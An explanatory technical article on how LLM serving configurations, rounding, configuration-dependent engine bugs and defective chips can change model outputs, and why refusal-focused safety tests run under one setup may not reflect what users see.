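# Configuration-dependent bugs and hardware settings in the safety testing of language models

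## How a language model is served and which settings can change its answers

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Most of its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that stay fixed while people use the model. To offer a model, a company has to load these weights onto servers with accelerator chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs, and similar hardware) and run software there that accepts requests, does the arithmetic and sends text back. Engineers call this serving, or inference.

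The *serving configuration* is everything besides the weights and the prompt that determines how a server computes an answer: the chip, the software version, the numerical precision, the input length, the number of requests the server handles at once, how the model is split across chips, and whether the server reuses stored intermediate results. Operators choose most of these settings for speed and cost. The answer should be the same under nearly all of them, but it sometimes differs. The cause may be harmless rounding or a *configuration-dependent bug*, a software fault that gives wrong results under some serving configurations and correct ones under others. A model with such a bug can pass its tests under the testers' configuration and still misbehave for users whose requests run under another.

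### From prompt to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to remove a wine stain. The application wraps the question in formatting markers, adds standing instructions from the company and sends the whole text to the service. A large service may run several pools of servers with different chips or software versions, and a router assigns the request to one of them without the user knowing which.

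On the server, a program called an inference engine, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang, handles the request. *LLM-Emu* (2026) places this software between the web interface that receives requests and the libraries of low-level programs that run on the chip. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that engines have many possible configurations because they have to support many model families on hardware ranging from phones to clusters of servers. The engine first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. The stain question might be a dozen tokens long and the company's instructions several thousand. *Sequence length* is the number of tokens in the input and the answer so far.

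*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides the rest of the work into two phases. In the first, called *prefill*, the engine reads the prompt. It already has all the prompt's tokens, so it can pass them through the model together. Each layer of the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. The attention step compares a token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the tokens' values. This lets the model use the earlier word "wine" when it processes the word "stain".

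Prefill ends with the first token of the answer. The engine then generates the rest one token per pass, in a phase called *decode*. In each pass it feeds in the newest token and computes the next one, until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the engine stores them instead of computing them again. This store, the *key-value cache*, takes up a lot of memory. For OPT, a model with 13 billion weights, Kwon and colleagues put it at 800 kilobytes per token, or up to 1.6 gigabytes for one request of 2,048 tokens.

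Engines can also keep the cache after an answer ends. When the user sends a second message, the engine reuses the entries for the earlier turns and processes only the new tokens. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls this "append prefill". The engine may therefore process the same conversation in one pass or in two, depending on whether the old entries are still in memory.

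A busy server usually works on several requests at once. During decode, the chip spends more time fetching weights from memory than calculating, and, as *GAUSS* (2026) explains, one fetch can serve many requests. The requests that the server computes together in one step form a *batch*, and their number is the *batch size*. Early systems assembled a fixed batch and waited for its longest answer to finish. The Orca system introduced continuous batching, now common, in which finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join after every token. An answer of 300 tokens may therefore share the chip with 10 other requests at its first token and 60 at its last.

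Prefilling a long prompt all at once would delay everyone else's next token, so some engines split the prompt into chunks and run each chunk alongside a decode step. Others run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, as *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) describes. Users control neither these arrangements nor the batch size, which depends on how many other people are sending requests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, points out that those other requests are part of the server's input but effectively random to any one user.

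### Scores, probabilities and temperature

Each pass through the model ends with one score for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 scores in all. These scores are the *logits*. The engine converts them into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

where z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called *temperature*. The engine then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is *sampling*. If the two leading candidates have logits of 5 and 4 and all others are negligible, a temperature of 1 gives them 73% and 27%. A temperature of 0.5 gives 88% and 12%. The lower the temperature, the more often the leading token wins.

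The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so engines treat temperature 0 as a special case and always take the token with the highest logit. This removes chance from the choice, so identical logits give an identical answer. A change in a single token, such as "Sorry" instead of "Sure" at the start, can still change the rest of the answer, because each token becomes part of the input for all later ones.

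Some services do not offer temperature 0. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the interface to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rejects any request that sets the temperature to a non-default value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts such requests, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). An outside tester of Opus 5 has to accept random sampling and repeat each prompt enough times to estimate how often each kind of answer occurs.

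### Number formats, kernels and the split across chips

A language model runs as a long series of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A tensor's *shape* is its dimensions, which depend largely on batch size, sequence length and model size. For example, if a model's internal vectors have 5,120 entries, the array that enters a layer during a decode step with 40 requests is 40 by 5,120. If one request finishes and none joins, the array in the next step is 39 by 5,120, so shapes change constantly on a busy server.

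Each number in an array occupies a fixed number of bits, called its *precision*. The format fp32 uses 32 bits and holds about seven significant decimal digits, while bf16 uses 16 bits and covers nearly the same range of sizes with only two to three digits. To save memory and time, many operators store at least the weights in 8 bits or fewer, which is called *quantization*. Storing 70 billion weights takes 280 gigabytes in fp32, 140 in bf16 and 70 at 8 bits. Quantization rounds the weights themselves, so nobody expects the answers to stay exactly the same, but operators usually hope they will be about as good.

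An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Even the 8-bit version of this model would leave little room on it for the key-value cache, so operators split large models across chips. One method gives every chip a slice of each weight matrix, and the chips compute partial results and combine them before the next layer. Another gives each chip a group of consecutive layers. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) lists how the model is split across chips, batch size, prompt length and the efficiency of the chip's programs among the factors that determine how efficiently prefill runs. Operators therefore have good reason to tune the split to their own hardware and traffic, and two companies that serve the same model may well choose different splits.

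A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator chip. Kernels usually process large matrices in smaller blocks, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, and the fastest way to divide the matrices depends on their shape. With a large batch, each core can handle whole rows. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so it is faster to split a single long sum among several cores. Kernel libraries contain variants for both cases and select one when the shape is known. The choice changes the order in which the chip adds the same numbers, which can change the last digits of the sum because the chip rounds as it adds.

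The *compiler* translates the model's code into instructions for a particular chip. It may merge neighbouring operations, rearrange them, or keep an intermediate result in a more precise format than the programmer asked for. A compiler upgrade can therefore change the arithmetic even when the model's code stays the same.

### Benchmark runs and safety tests

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To run one, an evaluator sends every task to the model, and a program or a second model grades the answers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls such evaluations a common measurement instrument that is particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short.

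A *safety test* checks which requests a model will comply with. The simplest kind sends harmful requests, such as asking how to build a weapon, and counts how often the model refuses. Other tests disguise the harmful request, or check for needless refusals by asking harmless questions that sound dangerous. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) runs harmful requests alongside two ordinary benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). This helps distinguish a change in refusals from a general change in answers.

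A safety test may run on a server configured differently from the one users reach. A tester might download a model's weights, load them in bf16 on one rented GPU and send 500 short prompts one at a time, so that the batch size is always 1 and no sequence exceeds a few hundred tokens. Customers of a commercial host may use an 8-bit version of the same model spread across eight chips, with batches that change with every token and conversations of 50,000 tokens. Kadadekar objects that safety evaluations often treat the serving configuration as fixed background, even though the same prompt may run alone, in a synchronized batch or under continuous batching. A company that tests through its own production service comes closer to its users' conditions, but it still samples only the server pools and traffic it encounters during the test.

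Official guidance has begun to address this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells outside evaluators to record the provider and any known serving details. The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance warns that quantization, engine bugs or a wrong chat template (the formatting markers around each message) can degrade a model in ways that overall scores barely reveal. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This comparison checks capability, and a model can match its published exam scores even though its refusals have shifted. The guidance does not cover refusal testing.

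Hosted services, unlike bare weights, also often include filters around the model. Claude Opus 5 ships with classifiers that refuse some cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic lets developers automatically rerun refused requests on another model. A refusal rate measured on such a service therefore reflects both the model and its filters, and when the fallback is on, some answers come from the other model.

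### Four causes of a changed answer

A model may refuse a prompt on Monday and comply with it on Tuesday, even though its weights and filters have not changed. Random sampling is a likely cause. If the first token of the refusal has a probability of 97%, about three runs in a hundred will start with a different token, even when the system is working correctly. Setting the temperature to 0 removes this cause, but the output can still change if the logits change. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's output still varies at temperature 0 because batches vary and cached entries are reused.

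This kind of variation can come from rounding alone. In bf16, numbers between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125. Suppose that a prompt run by itself gives "Sorry" a logit of 20.125 and "Sure" a logit of 20, but in a batch of 40 the chip adds numbers in a different order and the rounding swaps the two values. At temperature 0, the model then complies instead of refusing. Both results are within the format's rounding error, so there is no bug to fix. If "Sorry" had led by several points, it would normally have stayed ahead.

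A *software bug* produces errors that rounding cannot explain. For example, a kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 128 might skip the last block when it is incomplete. It would handle a 256-token prompt correctly but drop the last 44 tokens of a 300-token prompt, so the model would respond to truncated text. A fault like this, which degrades the output without a crash, warning or error message, is generally called a *silent error*. Liu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for internal anomalies that the engine fails to detect, and classify wrong text separately as "unexpected output".

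A *defective chip* has a faulty circuit, so it can produce wrong results even when the software is correct. For example, one multiplier in one core might return the wrong product for certain pairs of numbers. Requests processed on that chip sometimes produce errors, while an identical server with the same software and settings handles them correctly. The cause can be removed only by repairing the chip, replacing it or taking it out of use.

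An engineer who can hold the whole configuration fixed, including the other requests in the batch, can tell these causes apart by repeating the prompt and changing one thing at a time. Every row in the table except the one for random sampling assumes temperature 0.

| Cause | Same chip, same configuration | Another chip of the same type, same configuration | Another configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
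| Random sampling | Answer can change | Answer can change | Answer can change |
| Rounding | Same answer | Same answer | Answer can change where two logits are close |
| Configuration-dependent bug | Usually the same wrong result | Usually the same wrong result | Correct result under some configurations |
| Defective chip | Wrong result, perhaps only now and then | Correct result | Depends on whether the work still uses the faulty circuit |

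Some bugs depend on timing, for example when two cores write to the same place in memory and the result depends on which finishes first. Such a bug can come and go on a healthy chip even when every setting stays the same, so it looks much like a hardware defect until someone runs the same work on other chips. People who can reach a model only through its public interface cannot make most comparisons of this kind, because they cannot choose the chip or the batch.

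## How a bug comes to depend on batch size, input length or hardware

Serving software chooses between alternative pieces of code for matrix multiplication, attention, sampling and communication between chips. Before each step, the program checks a few conditions. In a simplified example, it runs kernel A for up to 16 requests on an H100, kernel B for more than 16 requests on an H100, and kernel C on an AMD chip. A fault in kernel B can affect only the larger batches on an H100, so a tester who sends prompts one at a time never runs the faulty code.

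Some bugs are in code that every request uses. The code may work correctly until a number grows too large for its format, or until it reads data that an earlier request left in memory. When this happens often depends on batch size, input length and hardware, so these bugs look much the same to users.

### Incomplete blocks, masks and windows

When a kernel processes a 300-token prompt in blocks of 128, the last block has 44 tokens and 84 empty places. Skipping this block would drop those tokens, so the kernel has to process it and ignore the empty places. Programmers usually mark these places as invalid with a mask.

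A wrong mask can cause a subtler error. The attention step takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. An empty place needs a score of minus infinity, because its exponential is then zero. If the kernel leaves the score at 0, the empty place adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum. Suppose for simplicity that all 300 real tokens also have a score of 0. The 84 empty places then raise the sum from 300 to 384, and the real tokens receive only 78% of the weight. At 256 or 384 tokens there are no empty places, so the result is exact.

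Mistakes at such edges are common in compilers too. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 confirmed bugs in torch.compile, the compiler of the widely used PyTorch library. All were reported between April 2023 and April 2025, and in every case the compiled model gave wrong results without a crash or warning. Twenty-three of the bugs arose when the compiler generated low-level code, seven of them because it did not handle boundary cases. Four others appeared only with edge-case inputs, which include particular tensor shapes.

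Masks also keep each token from using later ones, which is called causal masking. The correct mask is harder to build when the engine processes a conversation in pieces. Suppose the cache holds 1,000 tokens and the user adds 200. The first new token should have access to 1,001 tokens, including itself. A mask built as if the new piece were the start of the conversation would give it access only to itself. When the engine processes the whole text in one pass, the faulty mask is identical to the correct one, so the bug has no effect.

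*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, lists a related case, number 18358 in SGLang's public bug tracker. DeepSeek OCR 2, a model that reads text from images, gave different results in SGLang than in the reference implementation because SGLang had not updated the causal mask.

In some models, some layers attend only to a *sliding window*, a fixed number of the most recent tokens, while the other layers attend to the whole text. If an engine mistakenly applies the window to every layer, only inputs longer than the window are affected. With a 1,000-token window, a 600-token prompt still gives the correct answer, but in a 5,000-token prompt the last token can no longer attend directly to the first 4,000. A company's standing instructions come at the start of the text, so they are the first to fall outside the window.

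vLLM had this fault with Google's Gemma 3 (vLLM-17689). According to Gu and colleagues, accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description, fell by nearly 30%. The text stayed fluent. In an example they print, the model had to add up a food order, and it calculated 15 + 15 + 15 = 45 where the reference had 15 + 3 + 2 = 20. The developers followed wrong explanations for months before they found the cause. In SGLang, the same model produced garbage because the engine had set the wrong window size (SGLang-4807). That kind of error is easier to notice, and if the window is far too small, even short prompts reveal it.

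### Index overflow

A chip stores a table as one long line of numbers and finds each entry by its position, or *index*. In a table with V columns, the entry in row r and column c has the index

index = r × V + c

with rows and columns counted from zero. Programmers often store the index as a signed 32-bit integer, which can go no higher than 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Adding one more typically makes it wrap around to −2,147,483,648.

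Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and the engine builds a table of logits with one row for each token position. With 16,743 rows, the table has 2,147,390,208 entries, and every index fits in a signed 32-bit integer. With 16,744 rows, it has 2,147,518,464 entries, which is 34,816 too many. Only the logits in the last row from column 93,440 onward go to the wrong place.

In ordinary decoding the table has one row per request, so a batch of 40 is far below the limit. But when a user asks for the probabilities of the prompt itself, as some benchmarks do, the engine needs a row for every prompt token. One prompt of 16,744 tokens would then trigger the fault. Two prompts of 8,372 tokens would also trigger it if the engine built one table for both, although each works alone. In bf16 the table takes about 4.3 gigabytes, so it fits on an 80-gigabyte chip.

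A negative index often points outside the memory the program is allowed to use, and the chip then stops with an error. This happened in ONNX Runtime, an open-source engine for running trained models. *Fix int32 overflow in CUDA Gather kernel for large tensors* describes a table in Gemma 4 with 262,144 rows, one per vocabulary token, and 8,960 columns. Looking up any token numbered 239,674 or higher caused an overflow and an illegal memory access. Those tokens make up about 9% of the vocabulary, and prompts without them ran normally.

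Overflow can also be silent. OSV's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026), a 22 June entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a bug in the vLLM kernels that unpack quantized weights from the GGUF file format. vLLM reserved a full-size output array but shortened the array's dimensions from 64 to 32 bits before passing them to the kernel, so a count of 2³² + 1,000 would become 1,000. The kernel filled only part of the array, and the rest kept whatever the chip's memory had held before, possibly data from other users' requests. The bug was present from version 0.5.5 until 0.23.1rc0. OSV lists it as a possible data leak of medium severity, but a model that calculates with leftover numbers can also give wrong answers.

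Longer inputs make it easier to reach limits such as the largest value a row index can hold. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Industry Impact · Kernels* reports that AMD's kernels now use wider row indexes for prompts above 131,000 tokens. It also mentions protection against accessing the wrong row without raising an error.

### Models split across chips

When operators split a model across chips, the engine has to give each chip the right part of the weights and combine the partial results correctly. A mistake in this code has no effect when the model runs on a single chip. One step that can go wrong is normalization. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries (the square root of their average square). For the vector (3, 3, 1, 1), this is √5, about 2.24, so the correct result is roughly (1.34, 1.34, 0.45, 0.45). If two chips each hold half the vector and divide by the root mean square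 of their own half, the result is (1, 1, 1, 1), which loses the difference between the halves.

Gu and colleagues list four bugs that users noticed when they ran a model on several chips. In the table, "slices" means a split within each weight matrix, and "layers" means a split between whole layers.

| Issue | Model | Split | Symptom | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM-16296 | Llama 4 | Slices | Lower accuracy | Normalization used mismatched dimensions |
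| vLLM-23804 | Qwen 3 Reranker | Slices | Lower accuracy | The engine divided the final scoring layer wrongly |
| SGLang-21039 | Qwen3.5-4B | Slices, two chips | Garbled text | Calls to the feed-forward part of the layers passed mismatched arguments |
| SGLang-21093 | Qwen3.5-4B | Layers, two chips | Wrong results | The second chip did not load the weights that produce the logits |

Qwen3.5-4B failed under both kinds of split, for unrelated reasons. Its roughly 4 billion weights take up 8 gigabytes in bf16, so most testers would run it on one chip and see neither fault. The two cases of lower accuracy are harder to catch than garbled text. The Llama 4 model, for example, still produced answers, so users needed a comparison score to know that something was wrong.

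Splitting a model across chips can also disrupt token sampling. Liu and colleagues mention vLLM issue #6449, in which the engine did not synchronize the random-number generators across chips that held different groups of layers.

### Recorded and compiled graphs

One decode step may require hundreds of kernels, and with a small batch, launching them can take longer than running them. Engines therefore record the sequence of launches once and replay it as a unit. Nvidia calls this feature *CUDA graphs*. A recording has fixed tensor shapes, so engines make one for each of several batch sizes, perhaps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A batch of 13 then uses the recording for 16, with three dummy requests as padding.

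The recording also freezes any value that ordinary program code computed during recording. Suppose the code found that the longest sequence in the batch was 512 tokens and set the attention kernel to read 512 cache entries. If the engine later replays the recording for a 900-token conversation, the kernel ignores 388 tokens. An engineer who turns recording off to investigate gets correct answers. Gu and colleagues traced wrong output from whisper-large-v3, a speech recognition model, to CUDA graph capture in vLLM (vLLM-30777), and the developers confirmed the diagnosis.

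Compilers store earlier work in a similar way. When torch.compile translates a model, it keeps the result and reuses it if a set of conditions, called *guards*, still holds. A guard might require that the input has the same shape as before. If a relevant condition is missing, the compiler reuses a version that is no longer valid. Li and colleagues attribute five of the 116 bugs they studied to guards that didn't check tensor shapes, other input properties or changes in the model's internal state.

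Their example is a small model that stores the numbers 2 to 7 and returns the next one each time it runs. Over six runs, the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The guards did not detect that the model's internal counter kept changing, so the compiler reused an outdated version for the last two runs. A test that stopped after four runs would have passed. Similarly, a server can give correct answers just after it starts and wrong ones after it has handled requests of several shapes.

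### Number formats and chip types

Each number format has a largest value. In fp16, a 16-bit format with more precision than bf16 but a much smaller range, that value is 65,504. A kernel that stores the product of 300 and 250, which is 75,000, gets infinity in fp16 and a rounded but usable number in bf16. Whether a calculation overflows depends on the model's weights, the prompt and the format the kernel uses for intermediate results. In vLLM-33560, a version of Qwen3 in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia, lost accuracy because of overflow in one of the kernels for that format.

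Low precision can also make an error grow with input length. Above 256, bf16 can represent only every second whole number. A kernel that counts tokens by adding 1 to a bf16 total computes 256 + 1 = 257, then rounds it back to 256. The total stays at 256 even for a 2,000-token prompt, though it would be exact for a 200-token one. In vLLM-15393, an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for use in search, gave inconsistent results because running sums in bf16 accumulated errors. Each addition follows the rules of the format, so the problem is somewhere between normal rounding and a bug, but a programmer can fix it by keeping the total in fp32.

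Different chips often need different code for the same operation. Liu and colleagues note that the developers of llama.cpp, a popular engine for personal computers, write its operations by hand for each type of hardware. A mistake in one version may therefore be absent from the others. A shared compiler can also introduce bugs that affect only some chips. One of the bugs Li and colleagues studied appeared only when the compiler targeted Apple's graphics chips. In another, the compiler removed an absolute-value step from a mathematical function on Apple's M4 devices because it wrongly treated the step as dead code, meaning code whose result is never used.

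### Faults that need several requests at once

A server that works on many requests together has to keep their data separate. Liu and colleagues describe a failure to do this in llama.cpp (issue #3537). One of its sampling methods keeps adjusting a number as it generates text, and the program stored a single copy of that number for all the requests it was handling, so each answer altered the sampling of the others. The same code worked when it handled one request at a time. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's engine, failed when some requests in a group specified sampling settings and others did not (issue #1447).

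Such mix-ups can also happen in the key-value cache, because engines constantly free and reuse its memory. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated timed sequences of valid requests and ran them against vLLM and SGLang. They found seven failures in which one request corrupted or wrongly shared the state of another, and the developers confirmed all seven.

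They examined one of these bugs more closely by giving Qwen3-8B mathematics problems with known answers. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside an ordinary request, and ten times alongside a request that triggered the bug. The answers stayed stable in the first two conditions. In the third, the model often gave a different answer in fluent, well-organized text, and the server reported no error. Sometimes the model confidently stated a wrong number; in other cases it repeated its reasoning or gave the answer first and then argued for it.

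Zhao and colleagues also replaced the text of the triggering request with two unrelated texts. For each affected problem, the corrupted answer stayed identical bit for bit, so the other user's words had not leaked into it. The damage depended on the victim's prompt and on how the requests overlapped in time, so a tester who repeated the victim's prompt alone would get the right answer every time.

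Some faults appear only when several conditions occur together. Zhao and colleagues crashed SGLang with a sequence of 53 events that combined a nearly full cache, prompts close to the length at which SGLang splits them, simultaneous requests for a base model and two customized versions of it, and a burst of requests for one of those versions. SGLang handled each condition alone without trouble. The server kept answering normally for a while before it crashed, so it was hard to tell from the log which requests were responsible.

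### How common these bugs are

Two studies of public bug reports give a rough idea of the proportions. Liu and colleagues randomly sampled closed bug reports up to 1 December 2024 from each of five engines (llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM) and removed those that did not describe a real bug in the engine, which left 929 bugs. Two people developed categories of symptoms and causes on half of the bugs, then labelled the other half independently. Their agreement was 0.927 for symptoms and 0.873 for causes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

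Crashes made up about 65% of the symptoms. The rest included slow performance, hangs, features that did not work and wrong output. Unexpected output and what Liu and colleagues call silent errors together accounted for 134 of 932 symptom labels, or about 14%. Among bugs that appeared while the engine was running a model, unexpected output alone accounted for 18%.

Liu and colleagues assign 242 cause labels to configuration management, which is 23% of all cause labels. Some bugs have more than one label. Within this group, 105 labels concern settings or combinations of settings that the engine implemented wrongly, and 42 concern concurrency, the handling of several requests or workers at once. Most of the bugs in the group were easy to notice, since 153 led to a crash and only 30 to unexpected output or a silent error.

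The 23% is not an estimate of how many bugs are configuration-dependent in the sense used here. It includes 13 documentation errors and leaves out 138 labels for code that did not work with a particular type of hardware, which Liu and colleagues count under "environment". Another 184 labels are for wrongly implemented algorithms, and some of those faults may well appear only at certain input lengths or batch sizes.

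Gu and colleagues looked only at silent errors, broadly defined. They searched the vLLM and SGLang bug trackers for reports with words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage", checked the results by hand and found 90 cases. They studied the 70 that developers had closed, 33 from vLLM and 37 from SGLang.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | 30.6% | Faulty recording of execution graphs |
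| Model code | 25.5% | Wrong parameters or chat template |
| Kernels | 24.5% | Error in an attention kernel |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% | Rounding errors that build up in bf16 |

These percentages fit a total of 98 labels, not 70, so some bugs apparently have more than one cause. The causes are spread fairly evenly, so reviewing only the kernels or only the model code would miss most silent errors. According to Gu and colleagues, the precision group contains no faulty logic, so about a fifth of the labels concern correctly implemented arithmetic that still made the output noticeably worse.

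Gu and colleagues do not count how many of the 70 errors depended on the serving configuration. Developers switched settings on and off to narrow down the cause in more than 60% of the cases, but this does not prove that the settings mattered. Among the 17 errors that Gu and colleagues reproduced for their own tests, the four in the table of split models involve more than one chip. They had set aside errors that were hard to reproduce, including some that required particular hardware, so the true share of configuration-dependent bugs could be higher.

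### What public trackers leave out

Both studies cover open-source engines. Liu and colleagues excluded closed engines because their bug reports are not accessible. The five engines they studied had similar distributions of symptoms, with correlations above 0.9, which gives some reason to expect similar bugs in the private software of large AI companies. But that software may run on other chips, with other compilers and kernels, and the companies may test it more thoroughly or change it more often, so we can't tell from the public counts whether it has similar bugs.

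Trackers also over-represent bugs that people notice. A crash produces an error message that users can copy into a report, but they report a slight drop in quality only if they suspect it and have something to compare the output with. People who run an open engine can make that comparison by loading the same weights into a second program, as developers did in about half of the cases that Gu and colleagues studied. Customers of a closed service see only the text it returns, and the company need not tell them if it finds and repairs a fault.

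It is hard to tell how widely a bug was felt, even when its public record is detailed. The record of the GGUF fault lists the affected versions of vLLM, but not which services ran them, for how long, or how many arrays were large enough to trigger it. The share of bug reports that involve a given kind of bug is therefore not a measure of the share of requests affected. One rare bug on a busy service could affect more people than a hundred bugs in settings that hardly anyone uses.

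These studies also do not measure refusals. Gu and colleagues sort symptoms into lower accuracy, inconsistent output, nonsense, and other problems such as malformed data. A bug that made a model comply with a few more harmful requests without changing its benchmark scores would probably not have matched their search terms.

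## Output changes without a software bug: rounding and defective chips

A server's answers can also change even when its software is correct. The usual cause is rounding, which happens on every chip. Much more rarely, a chip has a physical defect and returns wrong results.

### Why the order of addition matters

On paper, the order in which someone adds a list of numbers makes no difference to the sum. On a computer it can, because the machine rounds after each addition. Thinking Machines gives this example in the programming language Python, where 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros:

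(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Python's floating-point numbers hold about 16 significant digits. Near 1e20, the numbers Python can store are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 has no effect and the subtraction gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1.

In bf16, the same thing happens with much more ordinary numbers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. Just above 1, bf16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each is less than half the gap and is rounded away, so the total stays at 1. In fp32, both orders give the same result.

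A language model's answer can change with the number of other requests in the batch, because that number affects the tensor shapes, which determine the order in which the kernels add numbers. This order is normally settled before the kernels start. Many engineers instead attribute changing answers to the many cores that work in parallel. If each core added its part to a total as soon as it finished, the order would depend on which core was faster. Thinking Machines shows that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time.

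### How batch size changes the order

Normalization needs the sum of the squares of all the entries in a token's vector. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chip with two cores and vectors of only four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the batch contains one vector, one core computes a + b while the other computes c + d, and the chip adds the results. If the batch contains four vectors, there are enough to keep both cores busy, so each core handles whole vectors, computing a + b, then adding c, then d. The first vector is the same in both cases, but its sum may differ in the last digits.

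Matrix multiplication consists of many such sums. A kernel divides the output into tiles and gives each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers in tiles of 128 by 128 makes 64 tiles, which would leave 50 cores idle on an H100 with 114. A method called *split-K* uses the idle cores by splitting each sum among several cores. Kernel libraries may also change the instructions. GPUs have special circuits for multiplying matrices, called *tensor cores*. Each tensor core instruction works on a tile of a certain size and may add numbers in its own order. With only one request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

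Attention adds up contributions from all earlier tokens, so the order of addition can also depend on the length of the text and on the cache. If a conversation has 1,000 cached tokens and few other requests are running, the kernel might divide the tokens among four cores, 250 each. With more requests, it might use only two cores, 500 each. Thinking Machines also describes a kernel that handles cached and new tokens separately in blocks of 32. With 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fit into four blocks. The calculation for a follow-up question can therefore differ slightly if the server has deleted the earlier part of the conversation from its cache, even when it is handling no other requests.

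Rounding can also differ between types of GPU. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, note that Nvidia does not officially document how its tensor cores round intermediate results, and that the behaviour varies between generations. They also ran an autotuner, a program that tries several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, on three types of GPU. It chose the same version on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on one GPU, the choice changed for 1 of the 9, because small timing variations decided between versions of almost equal speed. Two identical servers that run an autotuner at startup could therefore add the same numbers in different orders.

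### From a rounding error to a different answer

Rounding can swap two close logits, as in the earlier example of "Sorry" and "Sure", and it can also make them equal. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so logits of 12.05 and 12.04 both become 12.0625. Engines usually break such a tie by choosing the token with the lower vocabulary number, regardless of meaning. If rounding in earlier layers lowers the first logit from 12.05 to 12.03, it becomes 12 instead, and the engine chooses the second token.

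Near-ties between the top two candidates are rare for any single token. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions in answers from three small models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and only about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1. When they moved the models from one type of GPU to another in bf16, the gap changed by a median of 0.063. At the tokens where the answers first differed, the median gap was 0.125, which corresponds to odds of about 53 to 47 between the two candidates.

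A long answer has many chances to hit one of these positions. If p is the probability that a token flips and L is the number of tokens, the probability of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^L

Cooper and colleagues found that, for small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below x was roughly 0.06 to 0.17 times x. With a factor of 0.1 and a typical shift of 0.063, about 0.63% of positions are close enough to flip. Half of the shifts favour the second token, so p is about 0.3%. The chance of a different answer is then 27% after 100 tokens and 96% after 1,000. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the gap and the shift are independent, but predictions made this way were typically within a factor of about 1.5 of the measured rates.

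After the first different token, the two answers usually continue differently. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then again at six requests per second. Many pairs of answers began with hundreds of identical tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further run of tokens that matched position by position.

### How much the answers vary

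In September 2025 Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. With answers limited to 1,000 tokens, the model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At the 103rd, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are correct, so this first difference was harmless.

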